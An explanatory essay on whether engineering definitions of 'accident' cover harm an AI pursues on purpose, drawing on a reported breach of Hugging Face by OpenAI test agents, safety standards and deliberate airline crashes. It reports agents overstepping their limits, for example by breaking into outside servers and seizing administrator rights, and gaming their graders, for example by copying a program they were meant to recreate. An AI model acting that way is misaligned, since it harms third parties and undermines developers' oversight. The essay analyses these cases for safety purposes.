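# Can safety engineering's definition of an accident cover harm that an AI system pursues on purpose?

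## What is the difficulty with calling AI harm an accident?

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents for hacking skill when the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the instructions allowed only one intended way of solving each test task. Commentators called the event both an attack and an accident, using the phrase "accidental cyberattack" in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

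In ordinary speech, and in much of engineering, an accident is harm that nobody intended, while an attack is harm that somebody did intend. Safety engineering, the discipline that tries to keep aircraft, reactors and chemical plants from hurting people, has mostly dealt with accidents and left attacks to security. An AI system can now cause harm that its developer never wanted while working methodically toward a goal. It isn't obvious whether a definition of "accident" should depend on the developer's intent or on the system's apparent purpose.

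### The basic vocabulary

As a working definition, an accident (the US military says "mishap") is an event that causes a loss and was unintended, unplanned or undesired. Authorities differ on which of those adjectives they include, and the choice matters a good deal. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a guide to finding the dangers in a complex design, ideally before anyone builds it. It defines a loss as any outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable, such as a death, a leak of private data or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. In the handbook's example, the engineers of a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind direction or move the nearest city, but they can do something about whether radioactive material gets out. The release is the hazard, and deaths downwind are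 the loss.

The analyst decides what counts as "the system". Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over, which usually includes far more than a machine. In the Hugging Face case, the engineered system comprised OpenAI's models, the sealed-off computers they ran on, the server that supplied them with software packages, the monitoring tools, and the staff who read the alerts and decided whether to stop a test. The AI system was only the part made up of the models and the tools they could operate. An AI system can make good progress on its task while the engineered system around it fails badly. Here the hazard was that the agents had a path to the open internet. The bad outside conditions were login credentials exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own servers, and the loss was the breach.

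Safety and security are both ways of preventing losses, but they cover different causes. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes and leaves intentional harm to security. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) draws a similar line, assigning adversaries to security and accidental or environmental faults to safety. But its example of a company rule that refunds above $50 need approval doesn't fit neatly on either side. Someone could break that rule to steal or by honest mistake, and the company may lose the same money either way.

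Suppose an operator tells an AI customer-service agent to settle complaints quickly. The agent finds that a $90 refund needs a manager's approval, so it issues two refunds of $45. No thief is involved, but "mistake" doesn't seem like the right word either.

### How an AI agent comes to have a goal

The refund example assumes that a program can have something like a goal. A language model starts out as a program that continues text. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and training makes whatever the model did before a high score more likely next time. Willison (2026), who claims to know little about how this works in practice, describes it as giving the model a goal and having it take any steps necessary to get there. The score depends mainly on the result, so a method the developers would have forbidden can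 score as high as the one they intended.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the original and see the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to where the original was stored, obtained the program and submitted an exact copy. It received a good score, and training reinforced what it had done. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that this general kind of cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The models had also become persistent, rarely giving up on a task and often turning to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked.

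After training, someone gives the agent a task in plain words and tools such as a command line and a browser. The task sets the target, which the agent pursues by trying one approach after another, as it learned to do in training. "Goal" here describes how the agent behaves. It chooses steps that bring a result closer, and switches to different steps when those fail.

Experts disagree about whether AI systems have goals of their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts, one of whom attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has its own goals. Another accepted the phrase "pursuing a goal" for any AI system that can carry out harmful actions outside human intention, even if it acquired the goal very differently from the way a person would. This looser usage is enough to sort cases, and it doesn't require a view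 about machine consciousness.

### Who intended what

We can sort most cases by whether the developer intended the harm and whether the AI system pursued it. A system pursues harm, in this sense, if it causes the harm by working toward a goal, whether or not the harm is itself the goal.

| | The AI system did not pursue the harm | The AI system pursued the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not intend the harm | Sensor fault: false signals lead a spacecraft's software to cut the engines too early | Agent that breaks rules to finish its task: a service agent splits a refund to get round an approval limit |
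| The developer intended the harm | Misuse of a tool: a fraudster has a text generator write letters from a fake charity | Obedient weapon: an agent breaks into a hospital's network on its owner's orders |

The sensor fault is a real example, which Leveson and Thomas describe. The Mars Polar Lander's landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. ("Fault" is slightly inaccurate, since this noise was expected behaviour that the software requirements had left out.) Nobody wanted the crash and nothing on board was working toward it, so any sensible definition of an accident will cover it.

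When a person wants the harm, that person is often not the developer. In the table, "developer" is shorthand for everyone who builds, deploys or directs the system. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts harm by whether an agent's operator is benign or malicious. The fraudster's text generator only writes letters, while the agent in the hospital's network chooses its own route and carries out most of the attack itself. Both are misuse because a person intended the harm, and both belong to security. OpenAI expects criminals to deploy groups of such agents. The intention can also come from an outsider. In an example from *Who Owns This Agent?*, a browsing agent reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. Its operator is innocent, but there is still a human attacker to look for.

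There is no such person when an agent breaks rules to finish its task. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer for a user, comes close to defining this cell of the table. It describes "coordinated, goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome" that departs from what the user wanted, arises from innocent instructions and is distinct from a general mistake. OpenAI's report describes an instance that seems to have done no damage. An agent in training had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that its "updated" time showed a particular value, but the interface had no way to set that time. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to give itself full control of the machine, and changed the time.

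Harm that an AI system pursues on purpose is hard to classify because definitions that require an accident to be "unintended" rarely specify by whom. This seldom mattered when only people could intend harm. OpenAI's report describes the models' actions as "unintended", but it also describes the agents as exploiting Hugging Face "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". Both descriptions can be true if the first refers to what people intended and the second to what the agents intended. An agent can also pursue harm without wishing to do damage. The agent in this case deliberately gained access to Hugging Face, but an employee who helped write the company's post-mortem concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported.

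The categories of security fit no better. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that security reporting assumes a malicious actor and a victim. Hugging Face's staff found a break-in that seemed to fit this pattern and reported it to law enforcement. Five days after they made it public, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The only new information was about who was behind the break-in, and that was enough to make "accidental" a natural word for it.

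The table's two columns are also less distinct than they look. *Who Owns This Agent?* mentions a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. If the rate came from the configuration, this is close to a sensor fault. If the agent had raised the rate itself to get fresher prices, the case would belong with the refund-splitter. An outside observer might see identical traffic in both cases.

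Some analysts already treat the two kinds of harm separately. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case caps the probability of harm without human malice at 1 in 20,000 and divides that allowance equally between mistakes and "scheming", which usually means an AI system covertly working against the people in charge of it. Scheming is narrower than goal-directed AI harm, since an agent can split a refund without hiding anything.

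### The word, the blame and the prevention

People arguing about the July break-in tend to treat three questions as one: whether "accident" is the right word, who is to blame, and which methods would prevent a repeat.

Writers define "accident" differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the word for harm that comes about when nobody realises the consequences, and it classes an AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent under misalignment. By that definition, what the refund-splitter did would not be an accident if it knew the rule. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include successful optimisation among the sources of "accidental catastrophe", so harm can count as accidental even when the AI system did its task effectively, provided the designers did not intend the result. Leveson's definition, in *A Systems Approach to Safety and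 Cybersecurity*, is broader still and includes intentional events, as long as they are undesired, unplanned and cause a loss. Which usage is right depends on what the definition is for, so more facts about Hugging Face would not settle it.

Blame is a separate matter. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to both adjectives because they draw attention away from decisions that people at OpenAI made. They list warnings that the company received from late May onward, and they treat the break-in as a series of conventional safeguard failures of a kind for which companies can already be held accountable. They also deny that a model's outputs reflect any intent of its own, but their case against the company doesn't depend on that denial. In many places, a dog's owner is liable for a bite even though the dog may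 well have meant to bite.

Their stronger point is a practical warning that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. But this advice about where to look first applies whether or not the event was an accident, and calling it an accident need not excuse anyone. Willison, who had used the word "accidental" from the start, wrote that the training set-up "explains (but does not excuse)" OpenAI's lax monitoring.

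By the autumn, the law had not settled who is liable for harm caused by autonomous AI. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported that OpenAI was facing a suit over its agents' attacks, while Anthropic, a rival developer, was warning that the question of liability remained open. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026), Delangue wanted a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks but had no plans to sue.

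Prevention depends less on the word than one might expect. Many traditional safety methods estimate how often each component fails and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole. Leveson and Thomas point out that this arithmetic needs failures to be random, and that software and people don't satisfy the assumption. An agent working toward a goal violates it badly, because it keeps trying. Suppose each attempt on a barrier had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A single random fault would almost never get through, but 17,600 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9999^17,600, or about 83%. (17,600 is the number of actions in the whole Hugging Face attack, most of which failed, as Fortune reported. They were not all attempts on one barrier, and the formula ignores anything an agent learns from failing.)

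Security engineers are used to opponents who keep trying. OpenAI calls the models' actions unintended, yet its remedies include stronger isolation and several independent layers of defence, along with better monitoring and changes to training. Safety engineers can help too. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's approach to an AI agent that flags conversations suggesting a bomb threat. The possible causes of a loss it lists include the agent developing "a separate goal" of increasing its own learning, as well as a more ordinary design problem, training that valued privacy too highly. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to describe hazards with words like "unintended" and "accidental", which they consider ambiguous.

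So one person can consistently call the break-in an accident, blame OpenAI for it, and want to guard against agents much as people guard against burglars. Another can reject the word "accident" because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised their actions were out of scope. That person can be undecided about how much OpenAI is to blame and still want the same safeguards.

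## Does safety engineering really exclude deliberate harm?

Engineers take most of their definitions from standards, the published rules for designing and checking a product. When a US military contract calls for MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, the contractor has to use that standard's definitions. But the bodies that write standards define "accident" differently. They use the adjectives "unintended", "unplanned", "unwanted" or "undesired", sometimes to describe the event and sometimes the harm. Whether sabotage counts as an accident can depend on which adjective they use and what it describes.

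### The wording of the standards

The US military has used two of the adjectives to define a mishap. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), known as MIL-STD-882D, defined a mishap as an "unplanned event or series of events" that results in death, injury or damage. The department replaced it with *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, which defines a mishap as any event that results in "unintentional death, injury" or damage.

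The EU's railway safety directive (EUR-Lex, 2020) defines an accident as "an unwanted or unintended sudden event", or a chain of such events, with harmful consequences. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 glossary defines it as "any unintended event" whose possible consequences for safety aren't negligible.

Two broader documents don't define "accident". ISO/IEC Guide 51, which gives the committees that write safety standards a common vocabulary, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk and harm as injury or damage, without mentioning intent. IEC 61508 uses a similar vocabulary for electronic control systems that people rely on for safety, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high.

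| Document | Limiting words | What the words describe | A deliberate act by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882D (2000) | "unplanned" | The event | Unclear: the attacker planned it and the operator didn't |
| MIL-STD-882E (2012) | "unintentional" | The death, injury or damage | Excluded if the attacker's intention counts |
| EU railway safety directive | "unwanted or unintended" | The event | Included, read literally, but the death count omits suicides |
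| IAEA glossary (2022) | "unintended" | The event | Included by one entry, excluded by a table |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | None | Not applicable | No rule |
| IEC 61508 | None | Not applicable | Engineers should analyse it if it is foreseeable |

The change between the two versions of the military standard matters most for planned events. Suppose a depot schedules an engine test and the run-off contaminates a stream. The test went to plan, so it is hard to call it an "unplanned event". The 2012 wording still covers the contamination because nobody intended it. An extra sentence in the definition confirms that mishaps include "negative environmental impacts from planned events". That sentence, which does not concern sabotage, allowed environmental specialists to use the standard's method for assessing risk, as Rodriguez (2012) explains in *MIL-STD-882E*.

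A standard for weapons needs a word like "unintentional", because otherwise the damage a missile does to its target would count as a mishap. But the Department of Defense doesn't specify whose intention counts. A death by sabotage is a mishap if only the crew's and the manufacturer's intentions count, but not if the saboteur's intention counts too.

The department has since moved some way towards covering its own deliberate acts. In September 2023 it amended MIL-STD-882E to address civilian harm, which the new text defines as casualties and damage resulting from military operations. The definition does not mention intent. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, says the aim is for safety reviews to cover features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. Air strikes are deliberate, so safety engineers now have to consider some of the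 consequences of deliberate acts. Hales does not list the definition of a mishap among the changes. That definition could still change, since DeLuca (2024) reported that a review had found 62 gaps in the standard, and outlined how the Air Force might prepare a successor.

The railway definition contains an "or", so an event that somebody intended can still be an accident if it was unwanted. Read literally, this includes sabotage, which no railway wants. The way the EU counts suicides supports this reading. An appendix to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/798 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a killed person as someone who dies within 30 days as a result of an accident, "excluding any suicide". That exclusion would be redundant if a deliberate act could never be an accident. The appendix also defines a derailment as "any case" in which at least one wheel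 leaves the rails, and it contains no matching exclusion for sabotage. (This is an argument from wording alone. Lawyers often exclude the same thing twice to be safe, and an official compiling the statistics might well leave out a bombing.)

An IAEA glossary is inconsistent about whether deliberate harm can be an accident. Its entry for "accident" requires the event to be unintended but doesn't specify by whom. Its entry for "event", a term that nuclear operators use in reporting, covers any occurrence "unintended by the operator", including "deliberate action on the part of others". A note describes this as "identical in essence" to the definition of an accident, which would make sabotage an accident. But the table that follows separates accidents, which have "unintentional causes", from intentional causes such as sabotage and theft.

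The column for intentional causes covers unauthorised acts that are "malicious and non-malicious". A technician who disables an alarm to finish a job on time would belong there, because they broke a rule on purpose but meant no harm. So would the customer-service agent that split a $90 refund into two, if an AI system can act on purpose. The IAEA does not class such acts as accidents, but other safety documents cover some of them. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51 and IEC 61508, engineers should consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means using a product in a way that its supplier didn't intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. Disabling an alarm to save time would often qualify. The agent's refunds fit less well, because the definition refers to human behaviour.

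Single words in a definition shouldn't be given too much weight. Fraunhofer's *Accident*, a page on which the German research organisation collects official definitions, shows how much the wording varies. An EU proposal on nuclear safety copied the IAEA's definition almost word for word but replaced "unintended" with "unplanned". Canada's emergency-management vocabulary requires an accident to be unintended, unplanned and unexpected, while a Dutch list for hospitals requires only that it be unwanted. A Venezuelan road-safety glossary excludes intentional injuries. A Romanian one requires the event to happen independently of the victim's will, a condition that a mugging would meet. These definitions were probably written with the usual mishaps of each industry in mind, and it seems unlikely that many were written with any thought of a machine that makes plans.

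### Why security got its own standards

The split between safety and security is partly historical. Bieder and Pettersen Gould, in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, write that security during the Cold War mainly meant protecting the state from foreign powers, while industries such as energy and transport developed their own ways of preventing accidents. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made malicious acts a much larger concern for those industries. By then the two fields had different experts and practices. For example, safety researchers try to publish as much as they can, while security researchers may have to keep their results confidential.

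Safety engineering and security also stayed separate for a while because most safety-related control systems were closed, stand-alone products, so an attacker had to get into the building. *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, by Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, describes what happened as companies connected these systems to networks. Hackers took control of a Jeep Cherokee's brakes and steering through its entertainment system. A disgruntled former employee in Queensland, Australia, hacked a water treatment facility and released nearly a million litres of raw sewage into waterways and parks.

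Standards bodies mostly responded by writing separate documents. IEC 61508 recommends that engineers analyse reasonably foreseeable malevolent acts, but refers them to IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial systems, for guidance. Hänninen and colleagues found that the main European standards for railway control systems treated security as out of scope, apart from protection against unauthorised access, and that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, didn't mention security. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, published after they wrote, tells safety teams to communicate with cybersecurity teams. A separate standard for vehicle cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434, followed in 2021.

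Another good technical reason for the division is that attackers adapt. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob computes it again at his end. If noise has garbled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, since a 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in four billion. But Eve, who wants to change the message, can compute a new checksum for her altered version, and it will pass Bob's check every time. Measuring the noise on the line won't help Alice predict what Eve will do, and to stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

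The same problem affects larger systems. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate each risk by the severity and probability of a mishap, and the Department of Defense generally prefers frequency data to verbal estimates. That works for a pump, which doesn't change its behaviour to get around safeguards. But a burglar who finds a new lock on the door may try the window, so last year's figures for doors can become misleading once the owner acts on them. In *Safety Versus Security*, the blogger mitcdh considers calculated probabilities of malicious behaviour particularly hard to justify and observes that safety analyses typically leave malicious action out.

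With separate standards, however, a company can get a product certified as safe while it remains open to an attack that would injure people. Hänninen and colleagues tested a remedy on a planned fleet of vehicles for hauling material through an underground mine, some of which an operator above ground could drive remotely. They applied an ordinary safety standard for machinery but also considered intentional misuse. They found hazards that the standard's usual scope had missed because nobody had counted the causes as "failures". They could then rate the new hazards on the same scale as the old ones and choose countermeasures from safety or security engineering. This is only one case study, by researchers testing their own method, but it suggests that attackers are excluded because of the scope that committees choose, and that nothing in hazard analysis itself requires the exclusion.

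### "And" or "or"

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the handbook that the vocabulary of losses and hazards comes from, rejects the division between safety and security. In a chapter of a 2020 book edited by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, she defines an accident as "any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss". She points out that this definition does not distinguish inadvertent causes from intentional ones, so it covers security too.

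Her argument is practical. An operator might leave a valve open because a broken sensor shows it as closed, or because an intruder has faked the reading. The explosion is the same either way, and a safeguard that doesn't rely on the sensor could prevent both. Leveson therefore treats intent as a source of a few extra scenarios for engineers to add to an analysis they are doing anyway. (One of her examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges by spinning them too fast.)

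She traces her definition to the US defence industry after the Second World War, and believes that the definitions commonly used there let safety and security share one approach. MIL-STD-882E doesn't fully support this, because it uses "unintentional" where she uses "undesired". She also acknowledges that hazard analysis usually considers only inadvertent events. Her chapter is therefore better evidence of what safety engineering can cover than of what most safety engineers do.

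Leveson's own wording has changed. Her 1995 textbook, as quoted in Ladkin's (1998) critique of engineering definitions, defines an accident as "an undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected) event" that causes at least a specified level of loss. By 2020 the "and" had become an "or". She doesn't discuss the change in the chapter, but it can determine whether the definition covers an event that an AI system planned and nobody else wanted.

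In the refund example, the company didn't want anyone to get round its approval rule, but the agent planned how to do so. If the definition says "undesired and unplanned", an event must be both to be an accident, whereas if it says "undesired or unplanned", either is enough. Whether the refund was an accident also depends on whose wishes and plans we count.

| Whose wishes and plans count | Undesired? | Unplanned? | With "and" | With "or" |
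|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company's | Yes | Yes | Accident | Accident |
| The company's wishes, but anyone's plans | Yes | No | Not an accident | Accident |
| Anyone's wishes and anyone's plans | No | No | Not an accident | Not an accident |

(The last row assumes that the agent "wanted" the two refunds, in the thin sense that it selected them as a way to close the complaint.)

Leveson almost certainly means the first row. In her talk on safety and cybersecurity, she uses the stricter formula and still includes intentional events. A burglar plans a burglary, so "unplanned" there can only mean unplanned by the people responsible for the system. The last row, which counts everyone's wishes, would also exclude the burglary, because the burglar wanted it. On Leveson's reading, then, harm that an AI system pursues on purpose is an accident under either wording.

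The second row is the main concern, because an engineer who has only the text could easily read it that way. AI agents often write out their plans before acting, and an investigator who finds such a plan in the logs may hesitate to call the result unplanned. Showing that a system had a plan is easier than showing that it had an intention, so "unplanned" may cause trouble even for people who doubt that machines can intend anything. Changing "and" to "or" removes the difficulty as long as "undesired" refers to what people want.

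The change makes the definition very broad, though. Suppose the operators of a chemical plant vent toxic gas to prevent an explosion, and the gas makes some neighbours ill. They planned the release but didn't desire it, so it is an accident if the definition uses "or" but not if it uses "and". Stakeholders by definition find a loss unacceptable, so they will rarely desire an event that causes one. Almost any event that leads to a loss therefore counts as an accident, whether or not anyone planned it. Leveson seems comfortable with this, since she defines safety as freedom from "accidents (losses)". The broad definition suits an engineer who wants to prevent every kind of loss, but it is less useful for explaining how the Hugging Face break-in differed from an ordinary burglary, because both count as accidents.

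### AI safety and AI security

Recent writing on AI has mostly kept the older division. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* places "misaligned objectives" under safety, along with software bugs and errors in specifications. It describes a security problem as having an asset worth protecting, a vulnerability and an intentional adversary. The adversaries it lists are hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders, all people or groups of people. By this scheme, harm that an AI system causes in working toward its own goal is a safety problem.

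The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts prepared for governments, uses "safety" more broadly and includes malicious use, as *AI Safety vs. AI Security* acknowledges. This usage avoids the question of where goal-directed harm belongs, because almost everything falls under safety.

The narrower usage clearly places goal-directed harm under safety, because the developer didn't intend it, but may lead developers to choose the wrong defence. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* argues that knowing whether a threat is intentional is essential to choosing a defence, with checksums for noise and cryptography for Eve, a deliberate attacker. An AI agent rewarded for passing a check behaves much more like Eve than like noise. If it can edit both the message and the checksum, it may well learn that the quickest way to pass is to make them match. In OpenAI's account of its training,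 the agent that stole a program instead of recreating it did something similar. A defence designed only for random faults would probably fail against such an agent.

Bieder and Pettersen Gould describe another way to divide the fields, which doesn't involve intent. They describe safety as a system's ability not to harm its surroundings, and security as the surroundings' ability not to harm the system. Under these definitions, the July break-in was a safety failure at OpenAI and a security failure at Hugging Face. That is a sensible description, and it doesn't require us to decide what the agents intended. The refund is harder to classify because the agent cost its own company money, although some authors extend the scheme to cover a system that harms itself.

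Many standards and most hazard analysis in practice exclude deliberate acts, but the field as a whole does not. Leveson's definition includes them, IEC 61508 tells engineers to consider them, and the international definition that air accident investigators use has no general requirement that the event be unintended. Even where the exclusion is firm, it was almost certainly written with saboteurs or thieves in mind, who are outside the design and have purposes of their own. An AI agent is part of the design, and safety engineers have always worked to keep the parts of a design from hurting people.

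## How does aviation treat a crash that a pilot caused on purpose?

A pilot who deliberately crashes an airliner is probably the closest established parallel to an AI agent that pursues harm its developer did not want. The pilot is part of the engineered system. The airline hired them, a doctor certified them as fit to fly, and the aircraft's designers counted on them to keep it in the air. If the pilot then flies it into the ground, the pilot intended the crash, though the airline and the designers did not. Several such crashes have happened, and aviation investigators call them accidents.

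### What Annex 13 counts as an accident

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating crashes in Annex 13 to the treaty on international flight. According to SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, an accident is an occurrence associated with the operation of an aircraft, between the time anyone boards "with the intention of flight" and the time everyone has got off. It must also kill or seriously injure someone, or leave the aircraft significantly damaged, missing or impossible to reach. The only intention the definition mentions is the intention to fly, so a crash that meets these conditions is an accident whether or not someone caused it on purpose.

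One exclusion seems to concern deliberate acts, since injuries don't count if they are "self-inflicted or inflicted by other persons". In its restatement of the rule, Hong Kong's Transport and Logistics Bureau makes clear that this exclusion applies only to the clause on death and injury, not to the clauses on damaged or missing aircraft. If one passenger stabs another and the plane lands safely, there has been no accident. A hijacker who flies the plane into a mountain does cause an accident, because the wreck alone is enough, even if the exclusion covers the deaths.

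ICAO presumably wanted to exclude fights and heart attacks from accident investigations because investigating them teaches little about flying. As a result, investigators can usually tell on the first day whether an event counts as an accident, long before they know why it happened.

The wording has an odd consequence for AI. An AI agent isn't a "person" in the ordinary legal sense, so if one were flying a drone and deliberately hit somebody, the exclusion wouldn't apply even to the injury. (The drafters almost certainly didn't have this in mind.)

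### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone*, in 2016.

Less than 30 seconds after the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. He kept the door locked when people outside called on the interphone and when they later struck the door violently. He also ignored eleven calls from controllers in Marseille. The plane crashed about ten minutes after he changed the altitude setting. On the outbound flight that morning, he had selected altitudes as low as 100 feet while alone in the cockpit, which BEA thinks may have been a rehearsal.

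BEA's report on the Germanwings crash uses "accident" in its title and "deliberate flight into terrain" in its summary. BEA opened a safety investigation immediately, as European law provides. After hearing the cockpit recording, the investigators suspected "unlawful interference", the industry's term for acts such as hijacking and sabotage. The law then required them to give the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities but allowed them to continue their own investigation, which they did. French prosecutors ran a separate manslaughter investigation, as HeraldNet's *Germanwings crash* reported.

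BEA attributed the collision to the "deliberate and planned action" of the co-pilot, but it still investigated why he was flying. He had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if he relapsed. From December 2014 he had new symptoms and saw several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. None of the doctors told the aviation authorities, and he continued to fly passengers.

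The system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. BEA found that this safeguard was weak when the illness affected a pilot's judgement or when reporting it could cost the pilot money. If the co-pilot had lost his licence, his insurance would have made a one-off payment of about €60,000, roughly what his training had cost, and covered none of his lost income. His doctors also had reason to stay silent, because under German law they faced up to a year in prison for breaking confidentiality, with only a general exception for "imminent danger", which the law didn't define.

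Most of BEA's eleven recommendations address these conditions. They include closer follow-up of pilots with a psychiatric history, financial protection for pilots who lose their licences, and supervised flying for some who take antidepressants. BEA also asked for clearer rules on when doctors should report a patient, and for more peer support. BEA could recommend all this while still treating the act as intentional, because it treated the intention as having causes, some of which an airline or a regulator could change.

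The medical rules for pilots also rely on a calculation that does not hold for deliberate crashes. Under what regulators call the 1% rule, a pilot may fly with up to about a 1% chance per year of sudden incapacitation, because a second pilot can take over. ICAO assumes that the second pilot would fail to save the aircraft in only about one in 100 such emergencies. But a second pilot is much less help against a colleague who is trying to crash. Without that factor of 100, the acceptable risk falls from 1% to 0.01%, which is the target BEA suggests for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash. BEA concedes that this target may be hard to reach, and the specialists it consulted said that nobody can predict the onset of sudden psychosis.

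Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to stop attackers, but on this flight the reinforced door kept the captain out. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," BEA wrote. It still recommended no change to door designs, because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat. Three days after the crash, the European regulator had recommended keeping at least two people in the cockpit at all times. BEA thought this could help but would not be enough. In 1994, the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight had deliberately crashed with his co-pilot beside him.

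### EgyptAir 990

Nobody seriously disputed what the Germanwings co-pilot had done, but investigators of an earlier crash never agreed on what its co-pilot had done. On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir flight 990 dived into the Atlantic off Nantucket, Massachusetts, killing all 217 people on board. According to BEA's summary, a relief co-pilot was alone at the controls when he disengaged the autopilot and pushed the nose down. The captain came back and repeatedly asked him to "pull with me", but he kept pushing.

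The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the plane's departure from normal flight "as a result of the relief first officer's flight control inputs", but said it had not determined the reason for his actions. The Egyptian team blamed the plane, and Learmount, in *Flight International*, quotes its argument that a double failure in the actuators, the devices that move the tail's control surfaces, was consistent with the evidence. *Dawn* reported that EgyptAir rejected the theory that the co-pilot had dived on purpose. Learmount later wrote that, in interpreting the evidence, the two sides agreed only on the path the plane took.

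Both sides could call the crash an accident because Annex 13 didn't require them to decide first whether it was intentional. The NTSB also stated a cause without deciding this. Someone investigating an AI agent could likewise write that a breach resulted from the agent's use of stolen credentials and leave open whether the agent intended anything.

A drawback of this approach is that if investigators can't find out why a pilot pushed the controls forward, they can describe the crash accurately and still not know how to prevent the next one. Faulty actuators would call for changes to the Boeing 767, while a suicidal co-pilot would call for something like BEA's medical recommendations. Egypt and the United States also had something to lose, since the airline was Egyptian and the manufacturer American, and this probably affected the dispute.

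### When investigators suspect a crime

The NTSB investigates to find facts, not to assign blame. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its investigations have "no formal issues and no adverse parties" and are not conducted to determine anyone's rights or liabilities. The idea is that people will say more to an investigator who isn't building a case against them.

Under the U.S. Code, an NTSB investigation normally takes priority over any other federal agency's. Other agencies may take part in the investigation, but not in determining probable cause. However, if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, finds reasonable grounds to think that an "intentional criminal act" may have caused the accident, the NTSB must give up priority to the FBI.

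Congress evidently saw no contradiction in an accident that somebody caused on purpose. The event remains an accident after the NTSB gives up priority, and the main change is which agency goes first, which matters because both want the same wreckage and witnesses. Under the U.S. Code, giving up priority does not otherwise affect the NTSB's authority to continue its investigation. France reaches a similar result by running two inquiries side by side and requiring the safety investigators to share what they find.

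BEA began with an accident and came to suspect a crime. The July break-in took almost the opposite course, since Hugging Face first saw what looked like a crime and later learned that no person had planned it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company, too, first understood the event mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In aviation, such a change of mind needn't disrupt the safety investigation, which is open either way, but there was no standing investigation for AI agents.

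### Proposals to investigate AI agents the same way

Several people wanted to create a safety agency for AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable" with new technology and named the National Transportation Safety Board and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, as models, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). A week earlier, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that some experts wanted a new federal agency to investigate rogue AI.

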